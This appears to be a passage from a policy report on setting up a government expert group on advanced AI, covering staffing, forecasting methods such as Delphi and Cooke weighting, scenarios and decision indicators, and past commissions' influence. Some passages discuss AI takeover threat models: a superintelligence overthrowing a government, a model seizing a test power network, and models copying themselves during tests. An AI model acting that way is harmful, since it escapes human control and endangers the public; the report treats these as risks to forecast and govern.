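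A staff of four could include an editor who manages the work, a technical analyst, a forecaster and a policy specialist. Over nine months they would provide three person-years of work. Twelve members working three days a month would add about a year and a half, so the staff would do most of the drafting. If each staff member costs €120,000 a year and each group member is paid €600 a day, the group would cost about €550,000 through to the final report, plus travel and any commissioned tests.

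Three months is enough to review published evidence and identify urgent steps, but not to do new research. Norway has given Lysne's group only slightly longer than that for its full recommendations. An interim report can also influence the next budget.

A group given nine months would have about as long as the High-Level Expert Group took to write its guidelines, and that group had many more members to satisfy. It would have six months after its interim report for hearings, tests and a full set of scenarios. At the five-month doubling rate, the cyber tasks AI can complete would become about three and a half times longer over the nine months. If the group took a year and a half, its first findings might be useless by the time it published its last.

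**Six months between updates** is about how long open-weight models have recently taken to match the leading models' cyber abilities (four to seven months), so an ability that was new in one update could be available to anyone by the next. Quarterly updates would leave four staff little time for other work.

**A reply within 90 days** falls between the British and Canadian deadlines. The finance ministry has time to cost a proposal, and the answer still arrives before the next update. **Two years** is the standard life of a US advisory committee's charter. That leaves time for two updates after the final report, at fifteen and twenty-one months, which should be enough for parliament to judge whether the group is worth keeping.

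## How can a group report findings when experts disagree about the future?

A study group can ask all its members the same precisely worded question, publish the full range of answers, and explain which government decisions depend on who is right. For events a few years away, members can give probabilities. If probabilities would be guesswork, they can describe several possible futures and agree in advance which signs should lead the government to act. Most forecasters have underestimated AI's recent progress, so a group that reports only its typical view could easily mislead ministers.

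### What do experts predict in late 2026?

Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, provisionally gives "minimal AGI" a 65 per cent chance of arriving before 2028, according to Digg's *Shane Legg gives 'Minimal AGI' before 2028 a 65% shot* (2026). Ege Erdil, a researcher at the same company, sees about a 20 per cent chance that AI will rapidly speed up AI research in an "intelligence explosion" before 2029. The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel published Erdil's forecast alongside one from Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project in *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026).

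The table adds three more forecasts. Kanchwala (2026), in *'It's Soon': AI Mastermind Demis Hassabis Now Expects AGI Within Three Years*, reports the view of Demis Hassabis, Google DeepMind's other well-known founder. Paul Christiano, the alignment researcher who advised Britain's Frontier AI Taskforce and recently joined OpenAI's board, gave his in *Paul Christiano*, an interview with Patel (2026). The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports the third, from the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel (LEAP), a regular survey of more than 300 experts.

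| Forecaster | Event | Date | Chance |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shane Legg | AI can do the cognitive tasks that most people typically do | Before 2028 | 65% |
| Demis Hassabis | AI has human-level cognition across a broad range of abilities | By about late 2029 | Expects it, no figure |
| Ege Erdil | An intelligence explosion produces AI more competent than any human expert | Before 2029 | About 20% |
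| Daniel Kokotajlo | Same event as Erdil | Before 2029 | Over 50% |
| Paul Christiano | Superintelligence could overthrow the government, if nobody slows development | By November 2027 | 1 in 3 |
| Median LEAP expert | Most of the panel agrees that AI outperforms top professionals at nearly all non-physical work, at no more than five times the cost | By 2050 | 50%, if it happens before 2100 |

Averaging Legg's 65 per cent and Erdil's 20 per cent would be meaningless because they are the chances of different events. Both forecasts could be right, because AI could handle most people's ordinary mental work in 2027 without surpassing every expert in 2028. Legg expects "full AGI", which includes achievements such as new scientific theories, three to six years after minimal AGI, according to The Decoder's *Deepmind co-founder Shane Legg sees 50 percent chance of "minimal AGI"*. Erdil's median date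 for full automation is 2040.

Conditional forecasts are also easy to misread. The LEAP experts gave an 80 per cent chance that their event would happen before 2100, so their answers imply roughly a 40 per cent chance by 2050 (half of 80), not 50. Christiano's figure would no longer apply if the leading companies slowed down.

Erdil and Kokotajlo answered the same question, so their disagreement is real. They dispute whether AI systems with a fixed supply of computing power could make ten years of AI progress in about six months. A study group could look for evidence on that. The two also agreed that society needs a serious plan whichever of their probabilities is right, so a minister could act on that conclusion before anyone settles the dispute.

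Legg, Hassabis and Erdil all work for the same company, so the disagreement isn't simply between insiders and outsiders. Profession also explains little of it. *Introducing LEAP* compares the forecasts of computer scientists, economists, industry staff and policy specialists, and only 32 of 408 comparisons showed a statistically significant difference, about what chance would produce. Appointing an economist and a computer scientist therefore doesn't guarantee a range of views, and a government that wants one has to ask candidates what they expect.

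### Structured elicitation, step by step

Structured elicitation is a set procedure for collecting and combining experts' judgements, usually as probabilities. It has five steps.

1. **Define an event that someone can check.** "AI threatens the power grid" is too vague. A better version is: "Before 2029, a model on general sale takes control of the national AI institute's copy of a power company's network, without human help, in at least five of ten attempts." This gives a date, a test and a judge.
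2. **Collect private estimates with reasons.** If the most famous professor speaks first, others may adjust their answers to match.
3. **Share the estimates and reasons without names.** Someone who said 5 per cent may learn of a test result they had missed.
4. **Let everyone revise in private.** Members should say what changed their minds, so that readers can distinguish new evidence from a wish to fit in.
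5. **Combine the answers by a rule chosen beforehand.** Otherwise the chair could try several averages and pick the most convenient.

Forecasts depend heavily on how the event is worded. *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, by Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, reports the 2023 survey that produced the 2047 date in Norway's superintelligence report. The 2,778 AI researchers surveyed gave a 50 per cent chance of machines outperforming people at every possible task by 2047, but the same chance of every occupation becoming fully automatable only by 2116. Occupations consist of tasks, so the two answers are hard to reconcile.

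Reporting can go wrong even when the question is clear. LEAP asked its members what share of the panel would say in 2030 that a "rapid progress" scenario best matched reality. The average answer was 23 per cent, and the Forecasting Research Institute initially reported this as a 23 per cent chance of rapid progress. But someone who expects a party to get 23 per cent of the vote is not saying that it has a 23 per cent chance of winning. The institute corrected its report after readers objected. *Explaining a subtle but important error in the LEAP survey*, by the blogger titotal, sets out the mistake. A study group should have an outsider compare its summary with the original questions before publication.

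### The Delphi method

The best-known form of structured elicitation is the Delphi method, which researchers at the RAND Corporation developed in the 1950s. Experts answer a questionnaire anonymously, a coordinator summarises the answers, and the experts answer again. There are usually two or three rounds.

The Millennium Project used a faster version, called a "real-time Delphi", to study how the world should govern AGI. It first asked 55 AGI experts 22 questions, then turned their answers into 41 possible requirements and five models of global governance for a larger panel to rate. Panel members could return as often as they liked to read comments and edit their answers. Between 15 November and 31 December 2023, 338 people from 65 countries signed in, and about two thirds answered at least one question, according to The Millennium Project's *Requirements for Global Governance of Artificial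 General Intelligence* (2024).

Some proposals were clearly more popular than others. Seventy per cent of respondents gave 9 or 10 out of 10 to the ability to switch off an AGI that breaks its operating rules, but only 29 per cent did so for constant auditing by software inside the AGI. Ratings of the governance models were much closer, so reporting only their ranking could make it look as if the panel had chosen a winner. Fifty-one per cent of participants gave the most popular model a high rating for effectiveness, and 41 per cent gave the least popular one a high rating.

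The comments are more useful than the scores. For example, a government drafting a law on off switches would learn more from one participant's comment than from the 70 per cent figure. That participant warned that an off switch could itself cause damage or give attackers a way in, and suggested switching off parts of a system instead. Another participant preferred private competition to public regulation and asked who would regulate the regulators.

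The Millennium Project asked people which policies they liked, not how likely they thought AGI was, so its results can't help a minister decide how urgently to act. Its own network recruited the panel, and people who join a study of global AGI governance probably take the idea more seriously than most people do. A national group could use the same method with a fixed membership, and should publish members' first estimates next to their final ones.

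### Cooke's method

A Delphi panel usually counts every expert equally. The mathematician Roger Cooke developed a way to give more weight to experts who do better on test questions. Analysts have used it to assess volcanic eruptions and nuclear accidents, where data are scarce but decisions are urgent.

The analyst picks test questions whose answers are known, or soon will be, but that the experts don't know. For each question, an expert gives a low, a middle and a high figure. If the expert is perfectly calibrated, the true value should fall below the low figure 5 per cent of the time, between the low and middle figures 45 per cent, between the middle and high figures 45 per cent, and above the high figure 5 per cent. Over 20 questions, the expected numbers of true values in these four bands are 1, 9, 9 and 1.

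To score an expert over *n* questions, the analyst compares the actual share of answers in each band, *s*, with the expected share, *p*:

2*n* × the sum over the four bands of *s* × ln(*s*/*p*)

The calibration score is the probability that a well-calibrated expert would get a result at least this large by bad luck. The analyst finds it from a chi-squared distribution with three degrees of freedom. An expert with 3, 7, 8 and 2 true values in the bands gets a result of about 4.0 and a score of 0.27. An expert with 5 in each band, whose ranges missed half the answers, gets 20.4 and a score of about 0.0001. A separate score rewards narrow ranges, because an expert could otherwise do well by giving uselessly wide ones. The analyst multiplies the two scores to get each expert's weight, and usually gives no weight to experts below a minimum calibration score.

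A group studying AI could ask its members to predict next quarter's test results, computing prices or reported incidents, and would know within months who had predicted well. It is much less clear that this would identify who can best judge what AI will do in 2040.

### A worked example

Suppose five experts discuss the chance that an AI model will take over the test power network before 2029, and then estimate it at 5, 10, 20, 50 and 80 per cent.

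The **mean** is (5 + 10 + 20 + 50 + 80) ÷ 5 = 33 per cent.

The **median**, the middle answer, is 20 per cent.

The **geometric mean of odds** takes more work to calculate. Odds are the chance that something happens divided by the chance that it doesn't, so 20 per cent becomes 20 ÷ 80, or 1/4. The five odds are 1/19, 1/9, 1/4, 1 and 4. Their product is 1/171, and its fifth root is about 0.358. Dividing this by one plus itself turns it back into a probability, so the result is 0.358 ÷ 1.358, or about 26 per cent.

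These averages respond differently to extreme views. If the most worried expert moved from 80 to 95 per cent, the mean would rise to 36 and the geometric mean of odds to 33, but the median would stay at 20. A single answer of zero makes the geometric mean zero whatever the other experts think, so a group that uses it has to forbid answers of 0 and 100.

The choice of weights could matter more than the choice of average. Suppose the experts were weighted by their performance on test questions, and the weights were 40, 30, 20, 10 and 0 per cent, from the least worried expert to the most. The weighted mean would be 14 per cent. Reversing the weights would raise it to 52 per cent.

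What a minister needs to know is whether the disagreement changes the decision. Imagine that a successful attack would cost the country €250 million, and that the government can prevent it in either of two ways. Spare control equipment costs €20 million and is worth buying if the chance of an attack is above 8 per cent (20 ÷ 250). Rebuilding the whole network costs €100 million and is worthwhile above 40 per cent. If a model that can take over the test network would soon lead to a real attack, the group could write:

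> Our five members put the chance of this event before 2029 at 5, 10, 20, 50 and 80 per cent. The median is 20 per cent. Members with low estimates doubt that success on a test network would carry over to new systems, while those with high estimates point to rapid improvement in recent tests. Four of the five estimates justify buying spare equipment now. Only two justify rebuilding the network, and we recommend further tests before the government decides on that.

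All three averages support the same advice, so the group does not need to debate them. A government might reasonably pay more to avoid a disaster than this calculation suggests, but that is for ministers to decide.

### Does a single figure give false precision?

Five people arrived at the figure of 26 per cent by judgement, although it looks like a measurement. An average also hides differences in how sure experts are of their own answers. According to *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), about half the variation in the panel's forecasts comes from disagreement between experts and half from each expert's own uncertainty.

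Analysts make further choices before publishing a number. The surveys that Sandkühler and colleagues draw on ask each respondent for only three points, such as the chance of an event within ten years. To get a single curve, an analyst has to fit a distribution to each person's points and then combine the distributions. Adamczewski (2024) notes in *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* that both steps require judgement.

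Leaving out numbers can hide disagreement without resolving it, because experts may accept the same wording while having different odds in mind. In 1951 US intelligence analysts warned of a "serious possibility" that the Soviet bloc would attack Yugoslavia. They had all agreed to that wording, but when one of them, Sherman Kent, later asked his colleagues what odds they had meant, their answers ranged from 20 to 80 per cent.

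Numerical forecasts can also be informative. A study of about one million resolved forecasts on four platforms found that events generally happened about as often as the forecasts implied, according to EconoTimes' *Study Finds Collective Forecasts Tracked Outcomes Across 12 Domains* (2026). The study also found systematic bias in some of the most consequential areas, which a study group would care about. The best way to avoid false precision is to publish every estimate, round the average, and say "about a quarter" instead of 26.3 per cent.

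### How accurate have forecasts of AI been?

The most careful evidence comes from a tournament that the Forecasting Research Institute ran in 2022. Its 169 participants included experts on particular threats and superforecasters, who have excellent records at predicting world events. By 2025 the institute could check the forecasts for 38 of the 172 questions. *What did forecasters get right and wrong* reports that superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent, to the results that AI achieved on four tests. The biggest surprise was AI's gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad in July 2025, to which superforecasters had given a probability of 2.3 per cent and experts 8.6 per cent.

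The same people expected hydrogen made with renewable electricity to become much cheaper than it did, so they weren't pessimistic about technology in general. Across all 38 questions, experts and superforecasters were about equally accurate, and both did far better than members of the public. But typical individuals were no more accurate than two simple rules, "nothing will change" and "the current trend will continue". The group median was considerably more accurate than individuals, but still no more accurate than the second rule.

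Newer forecasts have also underestimated the pace of AI progress. In April and May 2026, LEAP asked experts to predict the length of software task that AI could complete 80 per cent of the time by the end of the year, measured by how long the task would take a human expert. The median forecast was 3.4 hours. On 8 May, while the survey was still open, the nonprofit METR reported that an Anthropic model had reached 3.1 hours.

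*Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (Todd, 2026) compares forecasts with 18 months of results. Superforecasters expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, but it reached $100 billion by July. In a December 2024 survey of over 1,000 AI researchers, the median forecast was that AI would solve a major open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. OpenAI published a computer-checked solution to one in September 2026.

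Todd chose which forecasts to include, and some were his own, so this is weaker evidence than the tournament. Most forecasters correctly expected no large effects on employment or economic output by now. Todd thinks company leaders were somewhat too optimistic, because what they promised in six months took six to eighteen months. A study group might therefore move its forecasts of what AI can do a little earlier, but it has much less reason to do so for economic change.

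The tournament also gives a reason to be cautious with Cooke's method, because people who did well on the short-term questions had no consistent view of the long-term risks. Their record therefore couldn't show whose long-term estimates to trust. Weighting members by their test scores makes sense for questions about the next year or two, but for questions about 2040 a group would do better to count members equally and explain their disagreements.

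AI systems can now make forecasts too. The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports that the two are roughly equally accurate on a standard set of questions. In *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results*, Wilson (2026) describes another contest, in which ten professionals easily beat a team of all 274 AI forecasters but beat a team of the ten best by a margin too small to be statistically significant. A group with four staff could use a few of the best systems to check its short-term estimates with little extra work. It should be more careful when the question affects the company that built the system.

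### Scenarios for when probabilities are not credible

Some questions depend on politics and public opinion as much as on technology. Nardo (2026), in *Forecasting alpha is running out*, reviews predictions about 2026 that Kokotajlo made years earlier. Most of the technical predictions came true, but most of the political and cultural ones didn't. A group would have little basis for giving a probability for how parliament will treat AI in 2035.

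The UK government used scenarios for this reason in its 2023 paper on frontier AI. Officials thought quantitative forecasts were of limited use because such forecasts may leave out new laws, public attitudes, or what people could do by combining several AI systems. With help from over 30 experts, they chose five uncertainties: how capable AI would be, who would own and have access to it, how safe it would be, how widely people would use it, and how well countries would cooperate.

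They then worked out which outcomes could plausibly occur together. This step is necessary because the possibilities multiply quickly. Three outcomes for each of five uncertainties would give 243 combinations, and most ministers will read about five. The officials settled on these futures for 2030:

- **Unpredictable advanced AI.** Open-source developers combine existing systems into highly capable agents in the late 2020s, and both accidents and attacks follow.
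- **AI disrupts the workforce.** Large companies automate work in some sectors with fairly narrow systems, and the public turns against AI.
- **AI "wild west".** Many different groups run moderately capable systems, and the authorities struggle with the amount of misuse.
- **Advanced AI on a knife edge.** A very general system spreads through the economy before anyone can test it properly.
- **AI disappoints.** Progress slows, and businesses find AI hard to use.

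Three years later, parts of several scenarios have come true. The officials noted in 2023 that AutoGPT, an early agent, often got stuck in a loop. Large companies have since released capable agents, sooner than in the first scenario, and open-weight models are a few months behind. Some agents have broken into other organisations' systems, much as the officials imagined. Frontier models are already too capable to fit the "AI disappoints" scenario, though businesses could still be slow to use them. The mass job losses of the second scenario haven't happened so far, and the leading systems are general instead of narrow.

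Scenarios can be useful even if they don't come true, because a minister can check a policy against each one. A duty to submit models for government testing might work if three companies build every powerful model, but it would fail in the "wild west" scenario. The government would then know that the policy depends on who has access to AI, and could monitor that.

British officials deliberately left out any largely favourable future, so their scenarios can't show what the country would lose by being too cautious. Norway's four scenarios have the opposite gap, since none shows slow progress. A study group should include at least one future in which its main recommendation turns out to be a mistake.

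### Indicators tied to decisions

An indicator is an observable event or measurement that a group agrees in advance to treat as a sign that a particular future is getting closer. It is most useful when the government has also agreed how to respond. The table gives an invented example based on METR's measurements.

| Part of the indicator | Example |
|---|---|
| Measurement | Longest software task that a model on general sale completes 80 per cent of the time |
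| Source | METR, with a check by the national AI institute |
| Threshold | 40 hours of work for a human expert, about a working week |
| Decision | Cut the deadline for power companies to install urgent security updates from 30 days to seven |
| Who acts, and when | The energy minister, within 30 days |

The threshold should leave enough time for the decision to take effect. Suppose the group thinks the serious danger begins when AI can do a month of work, about 160 hours, without help. A threshold of 40 hours is two doublings below that. Measurements of AI's progress have shown doubling times of five to seven months, so this threshold would give about 10 to 14 months' warning. That is enough if power companies need six months to change their procedures.

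At the same rates, AI would go from 3.1-hour tasks in May 2026 to eight-hour tasks between December 2026 and February 2027. Yet the median LEAP expert expected eight-hour tasks in 2030, and the median superforecaster expected them in 2028. With an indicator, the government doesn't have to decide which forecast is right.

But indicators can fail. METR's figure doubled from 1.5 to 3.1 hours in less than three weeks that spring, when METR added a single new model. Two jumps like that would use up all the warning time. Companies can also train models to do well on a known test, and skill at writing software differs from skill at breaking into a power station. The group should add a second indicator, such as a successful attack on the test network, and the government should act if either reaches its threshold.

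### Minority statements

A minority statement lets a member explain, in the published report, a disagreement that a range of numbers can't express. For example, the member may think the group asked the wrong question, or may accept its forecast but reject its advice.

The majority can be badly wrong about AI. Todd names Eric Schmidt as one of the few people who predicted AI's recent progress in mathematics. When Schmidt made the forecast in July 2025, the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". But confident outsiders are often wrong too. In December 2024, Elon Musk thought it increasingly likely that AI would surpass the intelligence of any single human by the end of 2025.

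A minority statement should be specific enough to check later, because readers can't tell in advance which kind of outsider wrote it. In the power network example, the member who estimated 80 per cent could explain in two pages which test results the others had underestimated, what result in the next year would change their mind, and why the government should start rebuilding the network now. The majority would reply in the same report. Since members give their estimates anonymously, nobody should have to sign a statement, but anyone who wants a recommendation changed should be willing to sign one. The group can return to the dispute in its next six-monthly update, when some of the evidence will be available.

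## Do expert groups change what governments do?

Expert groups sometimes change policy, but governments don't act on many of their recommendations. In a 1975 study, Thomas Wolanin traced the US government's response to 99 commissions and found that it acted on an important recommendation from roughly half of them. Amy Zegart found that US intelligence agencies fully carried out only a tenth of 340 recommendations for reforming them in the 1990s. Both results can be right, because a government may adopt a commission's main proposal and ignore many smaller ones.

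Groups on advanced AI are too new for research of this kind, so the evidence has to come from commissions on other subjects.

### Jordan Tama's 51 commissions

Tama's *Terrorism and National Security Reform* covers all 51 US national security commissions that reported between 1981 and 2006. Tama, a political scientist at American University, counts a body as a commission only if it is temporary and purely advisory and includes at least one private citizen. The Pentagon's AI Futures Steering Committee would not qualify unless the Secretary of Defense added a private citizen.

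Tama measured influence by checking whether the government adopted each commission's main recommendations, at least in part, within two years. He also asked commission members, staff and the responsible officials to rate each commission's impact from 1 (none) to 5 (very large). The median score was 2.95, according to reviews by Holsti, Dahl and colleagues (2012) in *Roundtable, Volume III, No. 16*. The 9/11 Commission scored highest, at 4.61, and a commission on women in the armed forces scored lowest, at 1.33.

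In Tama's statistical tests, commissions had more influence if they followed a disaster or scandal, if the executive branch rather than Congress set them up, and if their remit was narrow. The disaster or scandal mattered most. In normal times, officials and interest groups who like the existing arrangements can usually block a change. Congress takes longer than the executive branch to create a commission and choose its members, and by then politicians may have lost interest.

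Tama based the ratings on interviews with 209 people, but only between two and twenty for each commission, and some of them were rating their own work. Loch Johnson, one of the reviewers, finds it odd that a commission on terrorism scored higher (3.08) than the Aspin-Brown Commission on intelligence (2.78). The government adopted none of the terrorism commission's main recommendations over the next year and a half, while Johnson credits Aspin-Brown with several quiet reforms inside the agencies. Johnson worked for Aspin-Brown, so he isn't neutral either. Tama replies that the officials he interviewed would have known about quiet reforms and taken them into account.

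Tama also counts a recommendation as a success when the government adopts it, even if little happens afterwards. Another reviewer, Glenn Hastedt, cites a privacy board that came out of the 9/11 Commission's recommendations and was "virtually invisible" under two presidents. Tama has since extended his data to January 2009 and made them public in *U.S. National Security Commissions, 1981-2009* (2013), so other researchers can check the tests.

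### Amy Zegart's counts

Zegart sorted 668 presidential commissions from 1981 to 2001 by purpose and summarises the result in her book *Spying Blind* (Zegart, 2007). Of the foreign policy commissions, 61 per cent were "information commissions", which worked out of public view to give senior officials new facts or ideas. Only 32 per cent of domestic commissions were of this kind. The count is evidence of why presidents appoint commissions, but it doesn't show whether anyone used their reports.

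Zegart spent two years tracking the recommendations of twelve unclassified studies published between 1991 and 2001. Of the 340 recommendations that concerned intelligence, agencies fully implemented 35, several of which only called for more study, and partly implemented 30. Another seven led to changes of unknown extent, and 268 (79 per cent) led to no action.

The count gives minor and major recommendations equal weight, and three of the twelve studies came from think tanks rather than official bodies. It also stops at the attacks, so agencies had little time to act on the latest reports. This makes little difference to the result, because at most 42 of the 340 recommendations came from the four studies that issued reports in 2000 or 2001. Even if agencies ignored all 42, they also ignored 226 of the other 298, or 76 per cent.

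Tama says his results differ from Zegart's partly because she used a stricter standard, implementation rather than adoption. She also studied a decade without a major intelligence crisis, and his theory predicts little reform in such periods. Zegart told NPR that commissions were "almost worthless in terms of policy impact" (KPBS, *Once A Critic, Obama Now Embraces Commissions*, 2010). Her figures support that claim for intelligence commissions in the 1990s, but not for commissions in general.

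### Norway's commissions and their academics

Norwegian researchers have much larger samples but a weaker measure of influence. *Advisory Commissions, Academic Expertise and Democratic Legitimacy* (Holst and Christensen, 2017) studies commissions that Norway appointed between 1967 and 2013. It finds that the commissions relied more and more on academics and academic research, but it does not measure what governments did with their reports.

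In *The influence of advisory commissions on policy debates*, Christensen and Hesstvedt counted how often others cited the reports of nearly 1,600 commissions from 1972 to 2017. They found that commissions with more academics had more impact on policy debates. A citation is only weak evidence of influence, since a minister can cite a report in order to reject it. Governments may also appoint more academics to commissions on subjects that people were going to discuss anyway. Researchers on a University of Oslo project plan to measure text reuse as well, which would show whether a commission's wording turns up later in government papers.

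The result may not apply to Norway's neighbours. *Experts in governance* (Policy & Politics, 2025) reports large differences in how far academics take part, based on a study of more than 6,700 commissions in Norway, Denmark, Sweden and Finland.

Tama, by contrast, thinks an American commission's influence rarely comes from technical expertise. It comes from agreement among independent, respected members of both parties. The two findings probably differ because an American commission has to persuade hostile parties in Congress, while a Norwegian one reports to a ministry that routinely consults on its proposals. A country appointing a group on advanced AI should therefore consider who needs persuading. In a polarised country, two respected former ministers might add more influence than two more computer scientists, though the group would still need enough computer scientists to get the facts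 right.

### Britain's MAUD Committee, 1940 to 1941

In March 1940 Otto Frisch and Rudolf Peierls, refugee physicists at the University of Birmingham, calculated that an atomic bomb might need only about a kilogram of uranium-235. Most physicists had assumed it would take tonnes. The British government formed a small committee, later code-named MAUD, under the physicist George Thomson. It first met that April. Security rules initially kept Frisch and Peierls off the committee because they came from enemy countries.

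The committee organised experiments at several universities and reported in July 1941. It judged that a bomb was feasible, would need about 11 kilograms of uranium-235, would explode with the force of 1,800 tons of TNT, and could be ready by the end of 1943. One member, Patrick Blackett, thought the timetable was too optimistic. Winston Churchill's scientific adviser also doubted the date but recommended going ahead, and Churchill approved the project on 30 August.

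The United States had set up its own uranium committee in October 1939. Its chair, Lyman Briggs, received the British findings and locked them in a safe. Mark Oliphant, a MAUD member, discovered this when he flew to America in August 1941, and he began lobbying American physicists. In October, Vannevar Bush, who ran US wartime research, took the British conclusions to President Roosevelt, who approved a larger effort that became the Manhattan Project.

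MAUD is the best evidence that experts can assess a technology before it exists and get a national leader to act within weeks. The American committee had access to much of the same physics but achieved far less, so appointing experts was not enough. Oliphant's visit also suggests that someone has to promote a finished report.

However, MAUD's question was unusually narrow. Physicists could calculate how much uranium a bomb would need and test parts of the calculation in a laboratory, but nobody can calculate how much computing power superintelligent AI would need. Britain was also at war and feared that Germany would get the bomb first. The committee's finding led two governments to build the weapon, so a report on superintelligence would not necessarily make governments more careful.

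### The Warnock Committee, 1982 to 1984

The first baby conceived by in vitro fertilisation (IVF) was born in England in 1978. Four years later the British government asked a committee of sixteen, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock, to recommend policies on fertility treatment and embryo research. Its members included doctors, lawyers, social workers, a theologian and the embryologist Anne McLaren.

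The committee reported in 1984, recommending a licensing authority for clinics and laboratories and a ban on keeping a human embryo alive in a laboratory for more than fourteen days. Soon after that point, an embryo develops the primitive streak, the first sign of the future body's structure. Three members opposed all embryo research, and four others opposed creating embryos specifically for it.

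Parliament nearly rejected the main compromise. In February 1985 MPs voted by 238 to 66 for a private member's bill that would have prevented embryo research, but the bill ran out of time. Doctors and scientists set up a voluntary licensing body that year while the government consulted. In 1990 Parliament passed the Human Fertilisation and Embryology Act, which included the fourteen-day limit and created a statutory regulator.

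The case shows that a group can turn a deep moral disagreement into a rule that people can apply. A study group on advanced AI could look for similarly clear limits, such as a ban on releasing any model that copies itself to other computers during tests. These limits would be much harder to enforce. Embryo research took place in a small number of British laboratories that inspectors could visit, but the most powerful AI models mostly come from abroad, and people can copy an open-weight model in minutes.

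### The US National Security Commission on AI, 2018 to 2021

Congress created the National Security Commission on AI in August 2018. Former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt chaired the fifteen-member commission, which also included senior figures from Amazon, Microsoft, Oracle and Google. It had to recommend how the United States could develop AI for national security and stay ahead of its competitors.

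The members sent Congress batches of recommendations during 2020, and Congress put several into the annual defence act that became law on 1 January 2021, two months before the final report. Among other things, the act set up a task force to plan a shared national computing resource for AI researchers and allowed the Pentagon to create a steering committee on emerging technology. The final report was more than 750 pages long and came with drafts of laws and executive orders.

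Congress was more reluctant to spend money or found new institutions. The commission wanted $32 billion a year in federal spending on non-defence AI research by 2026 and a new academy to train civil servants in technology, but neither happened.

The Electronic Privacy Information Center, a campaign group, sued the commission in September 2019 for access to its records and meetings. That December a federal judge, Trevor McFadden, ruled that the commission was an agency under the Freedom of Information Act. In June 2020 he ruled that the Federal Advisory Committee Act applied too, rejecting the government's argument that a body could not be both an agency and an advisory committee. After the second ruling the commission opened its full meetings to the public. Congress continued to adopt its recommendations, so openness doesn't seem to have reduced its influence much.

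This commission is the closest American precedent for a study group on advanced AI, but it mainly studied competition with China and how the government should use AI. Many members of Congress already wanted the government to compete harder with China and use more AI. Stanford researchers had also campaigned for the shared computing resource, so the commission can't take sole credit for it. The case is weak evidence about whether Congress would accept advice to slow down a technology it wanted to promote.

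### Sweden's AI Commission, 2023 to 2024

The Swedish government appointed its AI Commission on 7 December 2023 to propose ways to strengthen the development and use of AI "in a sustainable and safe way". The chair, Carl-Henric Svanberg, had run Ericsson and chaired BP. The other ten members included professors, technology managers and an information security specialist. AI Commission (2024) records 28 meetings of the members and more than 200 with outside people and organisations.

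The report was due on 1 July 2025, but the members delivered it in November 2024 because they thought political decisions were urgent. They warned that Sweden had fallen from 17th to 25th place in an international AI index within a year, and ranked 57th for government strategy. Of their 75 proposals, the main one for public administration was an "AI workshop", in which public bodies would develop AI tools together on shared infrastructure.

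The Government of Sweden responded in early 2026 with its *Action plan for Sweden's AI Strategy*, which describes measures that address "major parts" of the commission's proposals. The government had adopted most of these measures in 2025. It assigned the AI workshop to the Tax Agency and the Social Insurance Agency and funded both. The heads of the two agencies had served the commission as high-level experts, so they had helped shape the proposal they now had to carry out.

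"Major parts" is the government's own assessment. Crediting the commission with the whole plan would exaggerate its influence, because the plan includes work that began before the commission reported. For example, the national mapping authority had completed one of the listed tasks, a roadmap for digital planning, by April 2024.

The case suggests that an expert group can work quickly and still get much of its advice accepted. It is weaker evidence about advanced AI, because the commission had a general remit. The members acknowledged concerns about "existential risks", but most of their chapters deal with electricity, data, skills and investment, and a government can accept advice on these without believing that AI will ever match people.

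### Would it have happened anyway?

A list of famous cases makes expert groups look more effective than they are. People remember MAUD because the bomb worked, and Warnock because Parliament eventually passed the law, but few remember the commissions behind most of Zegart's 268 ignored recommendations. Tama's study avoids this bias within its field by including every national security commission of the period, which is one reason to give it more weight than any of the four cases.

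A government may also appoint a group to support a decision it already favours. Hastedt notes that Defense Secretary Caspar Weinberger sponsored a commission on the 1983 bombing of US Marines in Beirut to advance reforms he wanted. Former officials told Tama that the commission's report strengthened Weinberger's side of an argument inside the administration, which led President Reagan to withdraw the troops from Lebanon sooner.

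In research on party representation in Norway's commissions, Forum and Hesstvedt (2026) challenge the Nordic countries' better reputation for neutral appointments. Hesstvedt and Christensen, who examined more than 400 Norwegian commissions and interviewed 26 civil servants and academics, expected politicians to control expert groups most tightly on subjects that attract public attention, and advanced AI is becoming one of those subjects.

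One way to look for an expert group's influence is to find adopted recommendations that powerful officials had opposed or that nobody in government had considered. The Robb-Silberman Commission, which investigated mistaken US intelligence about Iraqi weapons, proposed a national security service inside the FBI, which the FBI's director opposed, and a national security division in the Justice Department, whose officials disagreed about the idea. The White House had not been considering such large changes, according to Tama, but it imposed both within a year. On advanced AI, a comparable test would be whether a government that had promised light regulation adopted a binding safety rule after its own experts recommended one.

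### Are expert groups a way to delay decisions?

In 2008 Barack Obama mocked John McCain's proposal for a commission on the financial crisis as "Washington-speak for 'we'll get back to you later.'" Obama then set up several commissions as president. Zegart pointed out that a president always has too many problems to deal with at once, so it helps to be able to postpone one.

Politicians do appoint commissions to relieve pressure or delay action, but that motive is a poor guide to whether the report will matter. President Bush created the Robb-Silberman commission within days of a weapons inspector telling Congress that he had found no evidence of weapons of mass destruction in Iraq, and its remit left out how the White House had used the intelligence. Critics expected little from it, but it made 74 proposals, and Bush had his homeland security adviser, Frances Townsend, press each agency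 to act on them. In Tama's data, commissions that governments create after a crisis, often to deflect blame, lead to more reform than those created to promote a policy.

This reply is weaker for advanced AI, because those commissions reported while the public was still angry about a disaster or scandal. If ministers appoint an AI group in a quiet year, they may face no such pressure when it reports, and the delay could become permanent. Voters may not punish ministers for the delay either. *Attitudes toward Delegation to Presidential Commissions* (Reeves, 2017) found no significant difference in public approval between a president who acts directly and one who hands the issue to a commission.

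Acting on a group's report often takes longer than writing it. Warnock's committee took two years, and the government and Parliament took another six. Six years before December 2026, the best-known language model was GPT-3. A government that wants to show it isn't stalling can keep making urgent decisions while the group works, and ask the group for early recommendations, such as those the National Security Commission on AI provided. Sweden's government did not wait for its commission to report before instructing two agencies in 2024 to produce guidelines on generative AI. The agencies delivered them in January 2025, two months after the commission reported.

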